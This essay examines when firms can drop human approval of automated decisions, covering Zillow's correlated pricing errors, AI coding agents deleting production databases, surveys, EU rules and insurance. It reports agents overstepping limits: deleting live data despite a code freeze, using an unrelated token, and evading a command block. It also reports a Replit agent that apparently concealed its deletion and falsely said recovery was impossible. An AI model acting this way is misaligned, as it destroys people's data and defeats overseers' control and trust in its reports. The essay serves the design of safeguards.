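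Suppose a company buys 1,000 houses worth $400,000 each, and its estimate of each house's value is typically wrong by $20,000, or 5 percent. If the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, most of them cancel. The typical error on the total of $400 million is then $20,000 multiplied by the square root of 1,000, which is about $632,000, or $632 per house.

Now suppose every estimate is $20,000 too high because the company misjudged the whole market. The total error is $20 million, about 32 times as large, although each estimate is no worse than before.

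Real errors fall somewhere between these cases. Statisticians describe the link between two errors by their correlation, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always move together. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the typical total error for n houses is

$20,000 × √(n + n × (n − 1) × r)

| Correlation between errors | Typical total error, 1,000 houses | Typical total error, 10,000 houses |
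|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.6 million | $2 million |
| 0.01 | $2.1 million | $20 million |
| 0.1 | $6.4 million | $63 million |
| 1 | $20 million | $200 million |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice by comparing a few houses, yet it more than triples the total error for 1,000 of them. Growing from 1,000 to 10,000 houses would raise the total error only about threefold if the errors were independent, making the business safer relative to its size, but almost tenfold with this correlation. This helps explain Barton's remarks about being 10 or 20 times larger.

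Zillow's errors had an obvious common cause, a slowdown in home sales. Annual growth in the number of homes sold for $250,000 to $500,000, the range where Zillow seems to have been most active, fell from 48 percent in May 2021 to about 3 percent, according to Bank of America figures in Fortune (2021). A model trained on spring data would probably have overvalued many houses at once.

Even independent errors may fail to cancel, because the seller decides whether to accept. Suppose half of the company's offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low, so the average offer is right. If only the owners with high offers accept, the company overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys. Owners know about problems such as a damp basement or noise next door, so they have some idea which offers are generous. To discover this problem, the company has to check its estimates for the homes it bought,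 because the average error across all its estimates can still be zero.

Customers make the same kind of selection in shops. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention two failures of software that set prices by tracking competitors. In one, the software raised the price of a textbook to more than $23 million, which was embarrassing but presumably attracted no buyers. In the other, it priced thousands of products at a penny, and customers bought them, which cost small sellers up to £100,000. An operating limit as simple as a minimum price would have prevented the second failure.

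People's errors can be linked too. Zara's managers set prices for dozens of countries, but when they departed from the software's recommendations, they tended to choose lower prices. Those responsible for Zara-owned stores all made their decisions at headquarters in Spain, where they could influence one another. Giving decisions back to people reduces the risk of linked errors only if those people have different habits and information.

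### Counting the whole run of decisions

A company that resells houses keeps buying more during the months it takes to sell the first ones. Zillow bought about 105 homes a day in its last full quarter. If a buyer at that pace needs 90 days to see its first resale results, it will have bought about 9,450 homes before it has any direct evidence that its prices are wrong. If it paid $20,000 too much for each, it will already have lost about $189 million.

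The stakes of an operational decision therefore depend on how many similar decisions the system will make before someone notices an error that they share. For linked errors, a rough measure is

loss per decision × decisions per day × days until someone notices and stops them

By this measure, the house that looked like a $20,000 risk is part of a $189 million risk. Similarly, a retailer's $2 error costs $3 million if it affects 50,000 orders a day for a month. The earlier rule for dropping an approval step counts the loss from one error at a time, so a manager who applies it to linked decisions has to count the combined loss from all of them.

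Stopping the purchases didn't stop the losses either. Zillow announced in October that it would sign no new contracts for the rest of the year. It cited a renovation backlog and limited capacity, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). It still had to complete the purchases it had already agreed. It expected its stock of homes to keep growing until the end of the year, and to sell most of them only by the middle of 2022. An owner can reverse a house purchase by selling the house, but the sale takes months and the price depends on the market at that time.

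Having people approve more of the individual purchases would probably have helped less than it seems. An analyst who compares a house with recent sales nearby can spot that the software has missed a bad roof. But those sales come from the same market, so the analyst gets little warning from them that price growth will slow in four months. The share of errors that a reviewer catches, q in the earlier rule, might be high for mistakes about one house and close to zero for a mistake about all of them.

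Zillow's 2 percent target couldn't prevent the problem either, because the company could check its results against the target only after it had paid for the homes. A limit on the number of unsold homes would take effect sooner. If a company holds at most 2,000 unsold homes at $387,000 each, an 8 percent error across all of them costs about $62 million. The company could also tie the number of homes it buys each week to the number it has recently resold at the predicted price. Both limits slow growth, and Barton believed that the business could be consistently profitable only at a large scale. A company that needs that scale has to accept the larger risk or leave the business, as Zillow did.

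Retailers can find linked errors more cheaply. The car-parts chain's experiment tested two ways of making the same decision at the same time, assigning stores to each at random. A retailer that has handed its stock decisions to software could likewise keep a small share of stores on the older method permanently. Those stores should start to do better than the rest if the software begins making the same mistake everywhere, and their staff will still know how to order stock without it.

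## AI agents that change live software

A software company can often withdraw a bad change within minutes, while Zillow needed months to resell the houses it had overpaid for. That speed makes the approval step seem easier to drop for live software, but a change that deletes a company's only copy of its data can't be reversed.

### How an agent changes a running system

Engineers usually keep at least two copies of a system. Customers use the production copy, while engineers try out changes on a separate development or staging copy. An AI agent that changes production works roughly like this:

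1. Someone gives it a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a page that loads slowly.
2. It reads the code, the settings and the error records.
3. It writes new code, or a command for a server or database.
4. It sends the command with a credential, often a token (a string of characters that works like a password).
5. The server checks what the credential allows and carries out the command.

The server doesn't check whether an agent's command makes sense. If the agent's access token gives full access, the agent can delete a database as easily as read it. Deleting it can take only one line, because engineers designed such commands to save themselves repetitive work. A person with the same token could do the same damage, but an agent issues far more commands.

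Agents are attractive mainly because they are fast. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes how they help small teams diagnose and repair faults sooner. Suppose a shop's website fails at 3 a.m. and each hour offline costs $10,000. An agent has a repair ready, but the engineer on call takes 30 minutes to wake up, log in and approve it. Waiting for approval costs the shop $5,000, compared with $5 for the review of a steam target.

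Speed also matters in routine work. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with an automated check. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, users of this mode submit about 25 percent more code changes. Busier teams may have adopted the mode first, so it may not account for the whole difference.

### Rollbacks and deletions

When a company releases a new version of a program, it normally keeps the old one. If the new version fails, engineers can switch back, which they call a rollback. They can also release a change to 1 percent of users first and have software reverse it automatically if errors rise. A rollback restores the old version but does not undo everything the new one did, such as charging customers twice.

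Recovering from a deletion depends on whether another copy exists somewhere the command couldn't reach. Some services add a delay, known as a soft delete, which hides the data immediately but erases it only later. In the rule for dropping an approval step, a serious error cost l × T + R. With a delay, the permanent loss R occurs only if nobody notices in time, so the average loss per decision becomes

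p × (l × T + R × s)

where s is the chance that a mistaken deletion goes unnoticed until the data is gone. Suppose one deletion in 10,000 is a mistake and the data is worth $500,000. If deletion is immediate, the permanent loss averages $50 per deletion. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of the mistakes reduces this to $20. A 48-hour delay reduces it to $1 if people notice 98 percent of the mistakes within two days, and it doesn't hold up any work. The delay would do much less for records that people open once a year.

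### Replit's agent and a code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. After nine days, the agent deleted a production database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr.

SaaStr had not realised that Replit used a single database for development and production, which gave the agent direct access to the live data. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that his instructions also required human approval. But these were only instructions to the model, and Replit had no way to enforce them, so the agent could change the live data without the approval step Lemkin thought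 he had.

The deletion came after database queries returned no results. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked. A language model generates such an explanation after the event, so the explanation is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

SaaStr doesn't give a detection time, but says the agent tried to conceal what it had done. The agent also wrote that recovery was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to his posts reproduced by LatestLY. He nearly treated a reversible loss as permanent because he had relied on the agent that caused it to describe the damage.

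Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes within days. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the recovery documentation, and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. Replit's documentation now describes the agent's sessions as connected to the development database.

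The separation is the most valuable of these changes because it protects live data even if the agent ignores every instruction. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze. It advised businesses to use such tools for prototypes and less important applications, and to keep traditional development for critical systems.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes how an AI agent destroyed his company's production database on 24 April 2026. The company, PocketOS, makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging copy.

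Nobody had given the agent access to production. When it ran into a credential problem, it searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions throughout the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. The agent used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The project's written rules prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested.

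The deletion took nine seconds. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the command could not be undone, and it had also deleted the volume's backups. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people arrived to collect cars.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. It eventually recovered all of it, according to Abdelwahab in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site. PocketOS didn't know about this fallback, and it didn't help PocketOS's customers on Saturday.

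Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website. The agent instead used the API, which lets programs send commands, and deletions made that way took effect immediately. Eleven days earlier, in a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee had told another customer that API deletions were permanent. Nothing in the thread suggests that an agent was involved. Railway therefore knew about the gap but closed it only after the agent's deletion caused a much more public loss.

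Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to the API and the backups, and announced the change on 1 May (Railway, 2026). Crane also wanted confirmation steps that an agent can't complete by itself, and tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens already existed, but accepted that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

Both companies were small and recovered their data, but others have fared worse. In July, the Russian security-news site SecurityLab (2026) reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had mistaken a production database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. In October, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) described the loss of months of editing.

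### Fewer companies plan to drop human approval

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey by the technology publication VentureBeat. About 118 of the 140 respondents worked at organisations that deploy autonomous agents. Among those organisations, 56 percent either allowed some production changes based on automated tests alone, without human review, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75 percent in July. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

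The 56 percent is made up of 32 percent that already allowed unreviewed changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24 percent that were still preparing to do so. So fewer than 40 of the organisations had dropped the approval step for anything.

The respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and each month's group was different, so the survey didn't track changes within individual companies. The share of respondents with the final say on buying AI rose from 44 percent in July to 53 percent in August. This shift alone doesn't explain the fall, because the figure among these respondents also dropped, from 88 to 61 percent. But the July and August groups could differ in other ways, such as company size or industry.

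July's figure may also have been unusually high. In an earlier round of the survey, republished by Machine Learning Times, two-thirds of companies allowed unreviewed changes or were preparing to allow them. If that round was about as large and covered the same kind of company, the difference between its result and August's is within the sampling error.

Failures after testing may have caused the fall. Of the respondents whose organisations test agents before deployment, 61 percent had seen an agent or AI feature pass its tests and then fail customers within the past year. But VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, which covers the July survey round, reported that companies whose tests had misled them were the most likely to remove people from the process. This may be because companies that release more changes without review see more failures.

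News coverage may have contributed too. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that escaped its controlled environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The timing would fit, but Plumb notes that the data don't establish any cause.

*Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) reports an October survey from the software company Riverbed on IT operations, the work of keeping a company's networks and computers running. Ninety percent of respondents wanted to move towards autonomous operations within two years, but 77 percent said their organisation hesitated to let AI make operational decisions without human approval.

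The 77 percent and VentureBeat's 32 percent are compatible, because a company can hesitate and still hand over a few harmless tasks. In *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that most respondents wanted AI to propose work while people oversaw the important actions. The specialists who run the systems favoured supervision more than their leaders did. Fifty-one percent of respondents said they lacked enough oversight of how reliably their agents perform, so they can't build the track record that would justify dropping the approval step.

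### Agents that exceed their scope

*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey of 202 technology and security leaders that the research firm EMA conducted for Cequence Security. The 65 percent seems to combine the 29 percent who reported a measurable effect on their organisation with the 35.6 percent who had caught a near miss before it did material harm. More than half of the companies counted in the 65 percent had therefore apparently stopped the problem in time.

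*Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) gives a higher figure for agents that affected a business or its customers. The difference may come from the wording, because "gone rogue" could cover anything from a wrong email to a deleted database.

In EMA's survey, only 32.2 percent of respondents could detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes using automated tools, while 54.5 percent needed hours and manual work. Even minutes would be too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds and can't be undone, but hours would be enough if deletions were delayed by 48 hours.

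In Cequence's survey, 94 percent of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. Only 32.7 percent used least privilege, the practice of granting each agent only the permissions its task requires. At least 61 percent were therefore confident without following the practice that would justify it. Crane was in much the same position until he learned what his token could do. Cequence sells security products and benefits from alarming results, but that wouldn't explain why respondents were so confident.

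### Approving a command without knowing what it will delete

Requiring human approval for every action may do little to prevent incidents like these. In the Claude Code trial described earlier, testers refused only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. The automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands and, unlike the testers, did not get worse as a session went on, according to Hyrax, a technology blog.

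If one command in a thousand is dangerous, 10,000 commands would include ten dangerous ones. At those miss rates, people would let about nine of the ten through, and the automated check would let through about one. A company using the check should still ask whether the dangerous commands that get through have something in common, because an agent might repeat them. Anthropic left auto mode off by default for its Enterprise customers.

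Frequent permission requests can also lead people to abandon approval altogether. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways users avoided these requests. They could confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little harm, but this takes effort to set up. They could also switch off all permission requests, which is easy but usually unsafe.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course website DataTalks.Club, had switched them off while using a new laptop to add a second website to his existing cloud setup. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he explained how he still came to approve the command that deleted his production database. He was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud equipment. Terraform keeps a list of the equipment it manages, and its "destroy" command deletes everything on that list.

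The list on the new laptop was empty, so Claude Code began creating duplicates of existing equipment. Grigorev stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the real list from his old computer, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder without his noticing. The agent then suggested a single destroy command instead of deleting items one by one. He approved it without realizing what it would delete, and his website stopped loading.

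Grigorev teaches Terraform, so he knew exactly what the command does, but he didn't know what it would delete in this case. Reviewers are often in this position because an approval request may show the command but not what it will affect. Asking him whether to delete the live database would have given him a much better chance of stopping the deletion. Fortune (2026) correctly traced the loss to a setup mistake on the laptop, but the approval was the last chance to catch that mistake.

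The nightly backups vanished with the database. Amazon Web Services had kept a hidden copy, which took 24 hours to restore. Grigorev turned on deletion protection, moved the new project onto a separate list, and now exports a backup every night to storage that the destroy command can't reach. He kept both projects in one cloud account because separating them seemed excessive for someone working alone.

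### More review at Amazon

Large companies have teams to review changes, and Amazon seems to have relied on them more after its own outages. A Reuters story carried by WIXX relays a Financial Times report of a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon replied that user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, caused the outage and that it affected only a cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. It still introduced mandatory peer review for access to production. A misconfigured permission and an AI tool that acts on it can both contribute to an outage, so the choice of tool may still have mattered.

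In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that senior vice president Dave Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, less experienced engineers would need a senior colleague to approve changes made with AI. Amazon denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools.

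Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that in that one an engineer followed bad advice an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If that account is right, the AI was in advisory mode and a person took the action, so a rule against unapproved AI changes would not have prevented the incident. A senior reviewer might have recognised that the advice was out of date, but only if their own knowledge was more current than the wiki.

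### Sorting changes by what the agent can reach

Companies can save reviewers' attention by sorting changes according to risk. The following is an illustration of how a company might do it:

| Change | How to undo it | Reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Edit code in a development copy | Discard the edit | Direct control |
| Release a new version to 1% of users | Switch back to the old version | Direct control with automatic rollback |
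| Change who can see customer data | Restore the setting, though people may have copied the data | Approval step |
| Delete live data | Restore an independent copy, if there is one | No agent access, or a delay plus approval |

Abdelwahab describes a similar principle at Railway, which tries to make destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets Claude Code work without approval on all his own coding, but checks its reviews of other people's code before they go out. He could probably correct a bad review quickly, so he seems to care more about who bears the consequences than about whether they can be reversed.

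Many companies restrict the tasks they give agents. In a survey of 500 enterprises by Infosys and HFS Research, cited by Business Standard, almost 60 percent said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks. Only 12 percent were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

Sorting commands by name doesn't work well, because the same command can be harmless or ruinous. Grigorev's command would have removed some unwanted duplicates if the list had been the one he expected. An agent can also get around a block on a particular command. Grigorev recounted a story he had seen online in which a user blocked the usual command for deleting files, and the agent wrote a short program that deleted them anyway. He concluded that an agent working on anything serious should have no way to reach production.

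That would also rule out the overnight repair that makes agents attractive. A compromise is to let agents propose and check changes but let only a simpler program carry them out. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) tested such a design on Postgres, a widely used database. One AI drafts a change and tests it on a copy of the database. A second AI examines the request and the test results, and can reject the change. If it approves, a conventional program with fixed rules applies the change.

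In the test, leading AI models acting alone broke running databases 13 times. The divided design blocked 12 of those harmful changes and approved 99.7 percent of the safe ones. But PostgresAI was testing its own design, and with only 13 harmful changes, the true share it blocks could be as low as about 64 percent. The rehearsal gives the second AI a record of what the change did to a copy, which Grigorev didn't have when he approved his command. Because the design still let one harmful change through, a company using it would need a backup that none of the three programs can delete.

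## Safety rules, law and insurance

A backup that no AI agent can delete protects a company's data even when the agent fails. Hazardous process plants use similar safeguards against explosions and toxic releases, but their managers have less freedom to decide whether the extra protection is worth the cost. Technical standards, government guidance and European law affect what an AI system may control. Liability and insurance affect who pays if it fails.

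### Why the safety system stays separate

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. Plants keep these systems separate from the normal controls so that one fault can't both cause a dangerous condition and disable the protection against it. If a column's pressure sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller that relies on it may keep heating the column, and a shutdown system that shared the sensor would not react. A shutdown system with its own sensor, computer and valve can cut off the steam whatever the controller does.

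A safety instrumented system acts without human approval, so a plant may already depend on a very simple machine to act on its own in the most dangerous moments. CISA and ASD's ACSC class some of these systems as automation by fixed algorithms, which they distinguish from machine learning.

Engineers set the reliability this machine needs by working back from the risk the company will accept. In an invented example, a column's pressure rises dangerously once every ten years despite the normal controls. A relief valve deals with nine out of ten of these events, and one that gets past every protection would probably kill someone. The company will accept that at most once in 10,000 years. The highest acceptable chance that the safety instrumented system fails when the plant needs it is

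accepted frequency ÷ (frequency of dangerous events × chance that the relief valve fails)

or 0.0001 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.01. The system may fail on no more than one occasion in 100.

Suppose an AI system takes over the steam valve and upsets the column once a year instead of once a decade. The acceptable chance that the safety equipment fails drops to 0.001. If the plant keeps its old equipment, the expected rate of fatal events rises from one in 10,000 years to one in 1,000. The managers at Yokkaichi had good reason to rely on their separate safety equipment, but such equipment is adequate only if the AI doesn't cause dangerous conditions much more often than the method it replaces.

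### Why a learned model is hard to certify

For a conventional shutdown valve, engineers can estimate the chance of failure from how often such valves jam and how often the plant tests them. Suppose a valve has a 2 percent chance of jamming unnoticed in any year, and the plant tests it annually. A jam then goes undetected for six months on average, so the valve is out of action about 1 percent of the time. That would use up the whole allowance in the example, leaving none for the sensor and the computer. Testing twice a year would cut the average detection time to three months and halve the time the valve is out of action.

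Unlike equipment that wears out, a neural network may have been wrong from the start about some combination of conditions missing from its training data, and an annual test under ordinary conditions wouldn't reveal the error. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 100 emergencies takes about 300 emergencies without a failure. A plant that has one emergency a decade would need about 3,000 years. Simulation is faster, but it covers only the emergencies that somebody thought to simulate.

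Models with more inputs are also harder to check. If a model has two inputs and engineers divide each into 1,000 steps, a computer can check all one million combinations. With ten inputs there are 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one.

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. They add that auditors may struggle to trace AI decisions, and that existing international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than industrial equipment. The warning does not rule out a small model that engineers can test thoroughly, but the supplier would have to do that testing before a plant manager could rely on the model.

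### What the security agencies advise plants

The two agencies and their partners in five other countries published this advice in December 2025 for operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. They write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." They want owners to agree with the AI supplier, the equipment supplier and any firm that integrates the AI with the equipment on how to divide duties.

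They also advise that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, partly because it can make up plausible but false information. They are less clear about how far this applies to other kinds of AI. Elsewhere in the document, they mention without objection that some modern controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as maintaining a known safe state.

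Their advice on ordinary control is less strict. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without human involvement, but where AI does change the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when people step in. This is closer to direct control with an override than to approval of every action. A plant could reasonably say it follows this advice if it lets AI move a valve within operating limits and alerts an operator when a reading approaches those limits.

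The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. Owners should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before they switch, and their emergency procedures should include ways to bypass or replace it. With a written threshold, the operators at Yokkaichi might not have needed to make their phone calls. Owners should also train staff to check the AI's output by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

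BP and several cyber-security companies contributed to the guidance, so it probably reflects some industrial experience. Managers are not required to follow it.

### Stricter advice for AI agents

In May 2026, several of the same agencies issued separate advice on agents built on language models. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to use these agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. It also recommends considering simpler solutions, including eliminating a low-value process instead of automating it.

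The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action before an agent takes it. Their examples include resetting a system and deleting critical records. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval by classifying them by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

The three criteria include reversibility, which is welcome because it was missing from the executives' lists of obstacles to AI. They omit detection time, even though whether an action can be reversed often depends on how soon the problem is noticed. The agencies do recommend extensive monitoring and warn that agents can work faster than people can follow.

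The agencies advise making an agent stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain. Organisations should extend an agent's independence in stages and reduce it again after failures. The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree when the stakes are moderate, and also requiring human approval when the stakes are high. Agents built on the same model could easily make the same mistake, so their agreement may be less reliable than it appears.

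These controls for high-stakes actions are in some tension with the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks. The agencies may expect many organisations to ignore that advice. Two-thirds of the leaders in Kyndryl's survey said AI could already write to core business systems without approval. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed an incident that it thought illustrated these risks. It advised individuals, too, to have a person review and approve what their agents do.

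### When an industrial system is high-risk in Europe

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed most of these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates now stand as follows:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
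| AI Act duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

An industrial AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It can have a use listed in Annex III, which includes AI in critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. It can also be part of a product covered by one of the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or be that product itself. In that case, it is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the whole product.

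The July amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only improves performance, efficiency or convenience doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a system that reduces a distillation column's steam use doesn't count if its worst mistake would be a tank of impure product. If a mistake could burst the column, the system could count as a safety component even if its supplier describes it as an optimiser.

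Even then, the system would have to belong to a regulated product or a listed use, so many process optimisers will probably fall outside the high-risk rules. It is also debatable how to treat an AI whose failures would be dangerous without a separate safety instrumented system to stop them. Suppliers would presumably argue that the separate system removes the danger, which gives them another reason to insist on one.

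A supplier that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling the same type and model without new certification until it makes a significant design change. A manager could therefore buy a system in 2029 that has never met the new requirements. It is unclear whether retraining a model on fresh plant data would count as a significant change. If it did, suppliers might put off improvements to avoid certification.

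### Oversight without an approval step

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. Oversight should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting, according to the European Commission's official page *Article 14*. The text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes three abilities that matter in a plant: the people in charge must be able to interpret the output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

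None of this requires a person to approve each action of an industrial system. The listed abilities are compatible with direct control by the AI as long as somebody can intervene. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

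A slow conveyor can usually just stop, but a column full of boiling liquid is harder to halt safely and needs a controlled transfer to its fallback. The faster a bad decision takes effect, the more the firm has to rely on operating limits instead of the stop button.

The firm that uses a high-risk system has duties too. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Authority may be the hardest of these to provide, since an operator who can press the stop button lacks real authority if they expect a reprimand for lost production.

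### Machines with learned safety functions

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 machinery directive. According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" before sale, as well as machines with such systems built in, so the manufacturer can't simply declare them safe. An example would be a camera system that uses machine learning to detect hands and stops a press when it detects one.

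The meaning of "self-evolving" is open to dispute. Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that the term covers a trained model even if it stops learning once it is in use. On that reading, most safety functions based on machine learning would need an outside assessment. Intertek sells such assessments, so it benefits from a broad reading. But an assessor has the same difficulty with a model that has stopped learning as with one that still learns, because nobody wrote down the rules the model learned.

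The regulation also restricts how machines that act with some autonomy may behave:

- They must not act beyond their defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even while it is learning, if the change could be dangerous.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times.
- The machine must communicate what it plans to do to operators in a way they can understand.

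The European regulation also bars any machine from starting unexpectedly when a lost network connection returns. Two stranded trucks in Western Australia created this kind of hazard when they drove off, although European law doesn't apply there. The regulation treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them, so a manufacturer can't justify a dangerous design by relying on an operator to press the stop button.

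The July amendment moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies high-risk duties directly. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements, including on human oversight, into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says that a manufacturer should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. A company that orders a machine in 2027 will therefore know the rules for learned safety functions but may not yet know the wording of the later oversight rules.

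The compulsory assessment does not apply to machine learning that has no safety function. A manufacturer can let a learned model choose a machine's speed and use a conventional device with fixed limits to stop the machine. Yokkaichi used this division, and the regulation makes it both cheaper and easier to defend.

### Who answers for a loss

These rules assign duties, but they don't by themselves determine who compensates an injured worker or a customer. The AI Act leaves the firm's other obligations under European and national law in place, so who pays can differ between countries. It also depends on the contracts and on what went wrong.

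If a bad steam target leads to a ruined compressor, the plant might blame the AI supplier's model. The supplier might say the plant set the operating limits too wide, and both might suspect that the integrator connected a sensor wrongly. Each explanation may be partly true, as with Amazon's outage in December 2025.

The cause of a failure is harder to establish when several agents work together. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe agents that jointly approve a payment wrongly and leave records too incomplete to show which one made the error. They recommend that firms define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a note on this advice by the law firm Crowell & Moring, urges companies to build "defensible records of risk mitigation". Although the guidance is voluntary, it may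 still matter because a claimant could cite it as a description of what a careful firm does.

The Machinery Regulation requires some of these records. Machines must be able to keep a log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload, and self-evolving machines must be able to store data on safety decisions made by software for a year. The stated purpose is only to show the authorities that the machine complies, so a firm that wants such data for a dispute with its supplier should secure access in the contract. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest other useful terms, such as requiring the supplier to report signs that its AI can give improper advice and allowing the plant to switch AI features off.

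Requiring an operator to approve the AI's settings can make accountability look clearer than it is. If the operator approves a bad steam target, the records will show who approved it but not whether that person had the time or information to recognise the mistake. A manager who keeps the approval step mainly for the signature is protecting the firm, or himself, by leaving the operator to take the blame.

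### What an insurance exclusion does to the decision

Insurance affects how much of a loss the firm bears, so an exclusion for AI could reverse a decision to drop the approval step. In a hypothetical example, one decision in a million causes $20 million of damage, a review costs $5, and the reviewer catches 60 percent of errors. If the firm's policy covers the damage with a $1 million deductible, a review saves the firm $0.60 on average, less than it costs. If the policy excludes damage caused by AI, the same review saves $12 on average, more than it costs.

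Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because they can rarely estimate a new system's error rate, and if 1,000 customers use the same model, all of them may claim in the same week. An insurer could refuse to cover such losses, charge more, or require a tested fallback or an approval step as a condition of cover. Such a condition would bind managers more tightly than voluntary guidance does.

An insurance policy's definition of AI deserves attention before the handover. CISA and ASD's ACSC use a broad definition from US law and treat even ordinary fixed control logic as a form of AI that doesn't learn. If a policy excludes AI and defines it in a similar way, a plant could lose cover for equipment it has run for decades.

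The payout also depends on how the policy counts linked failures. Suppose the same faulty update causes $300,000 of damage at each of ten plants, and the firm pays the first $250,000 of any event. If the policy treats the damage as one event, the insurer pays $2.75 million of the $3 million. If it treats each plant as a separate event, the insurer pays only $500,000. A policy that covers a single equipment failure well may therefore offer little protection against the linked errors that AI makes more likely.

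### Human control and human error

Supporters of these rules argue that people should stay in charge where harm is irreversible, because compensation can't restore a life and nobody can show in advance that a new system's failures are rare enough. A low failure rate is indeed hard to prove. The deletion at PocketOS also supports their view, since a confirmation step that the agent couldn't complete alone would probably have prevented it.

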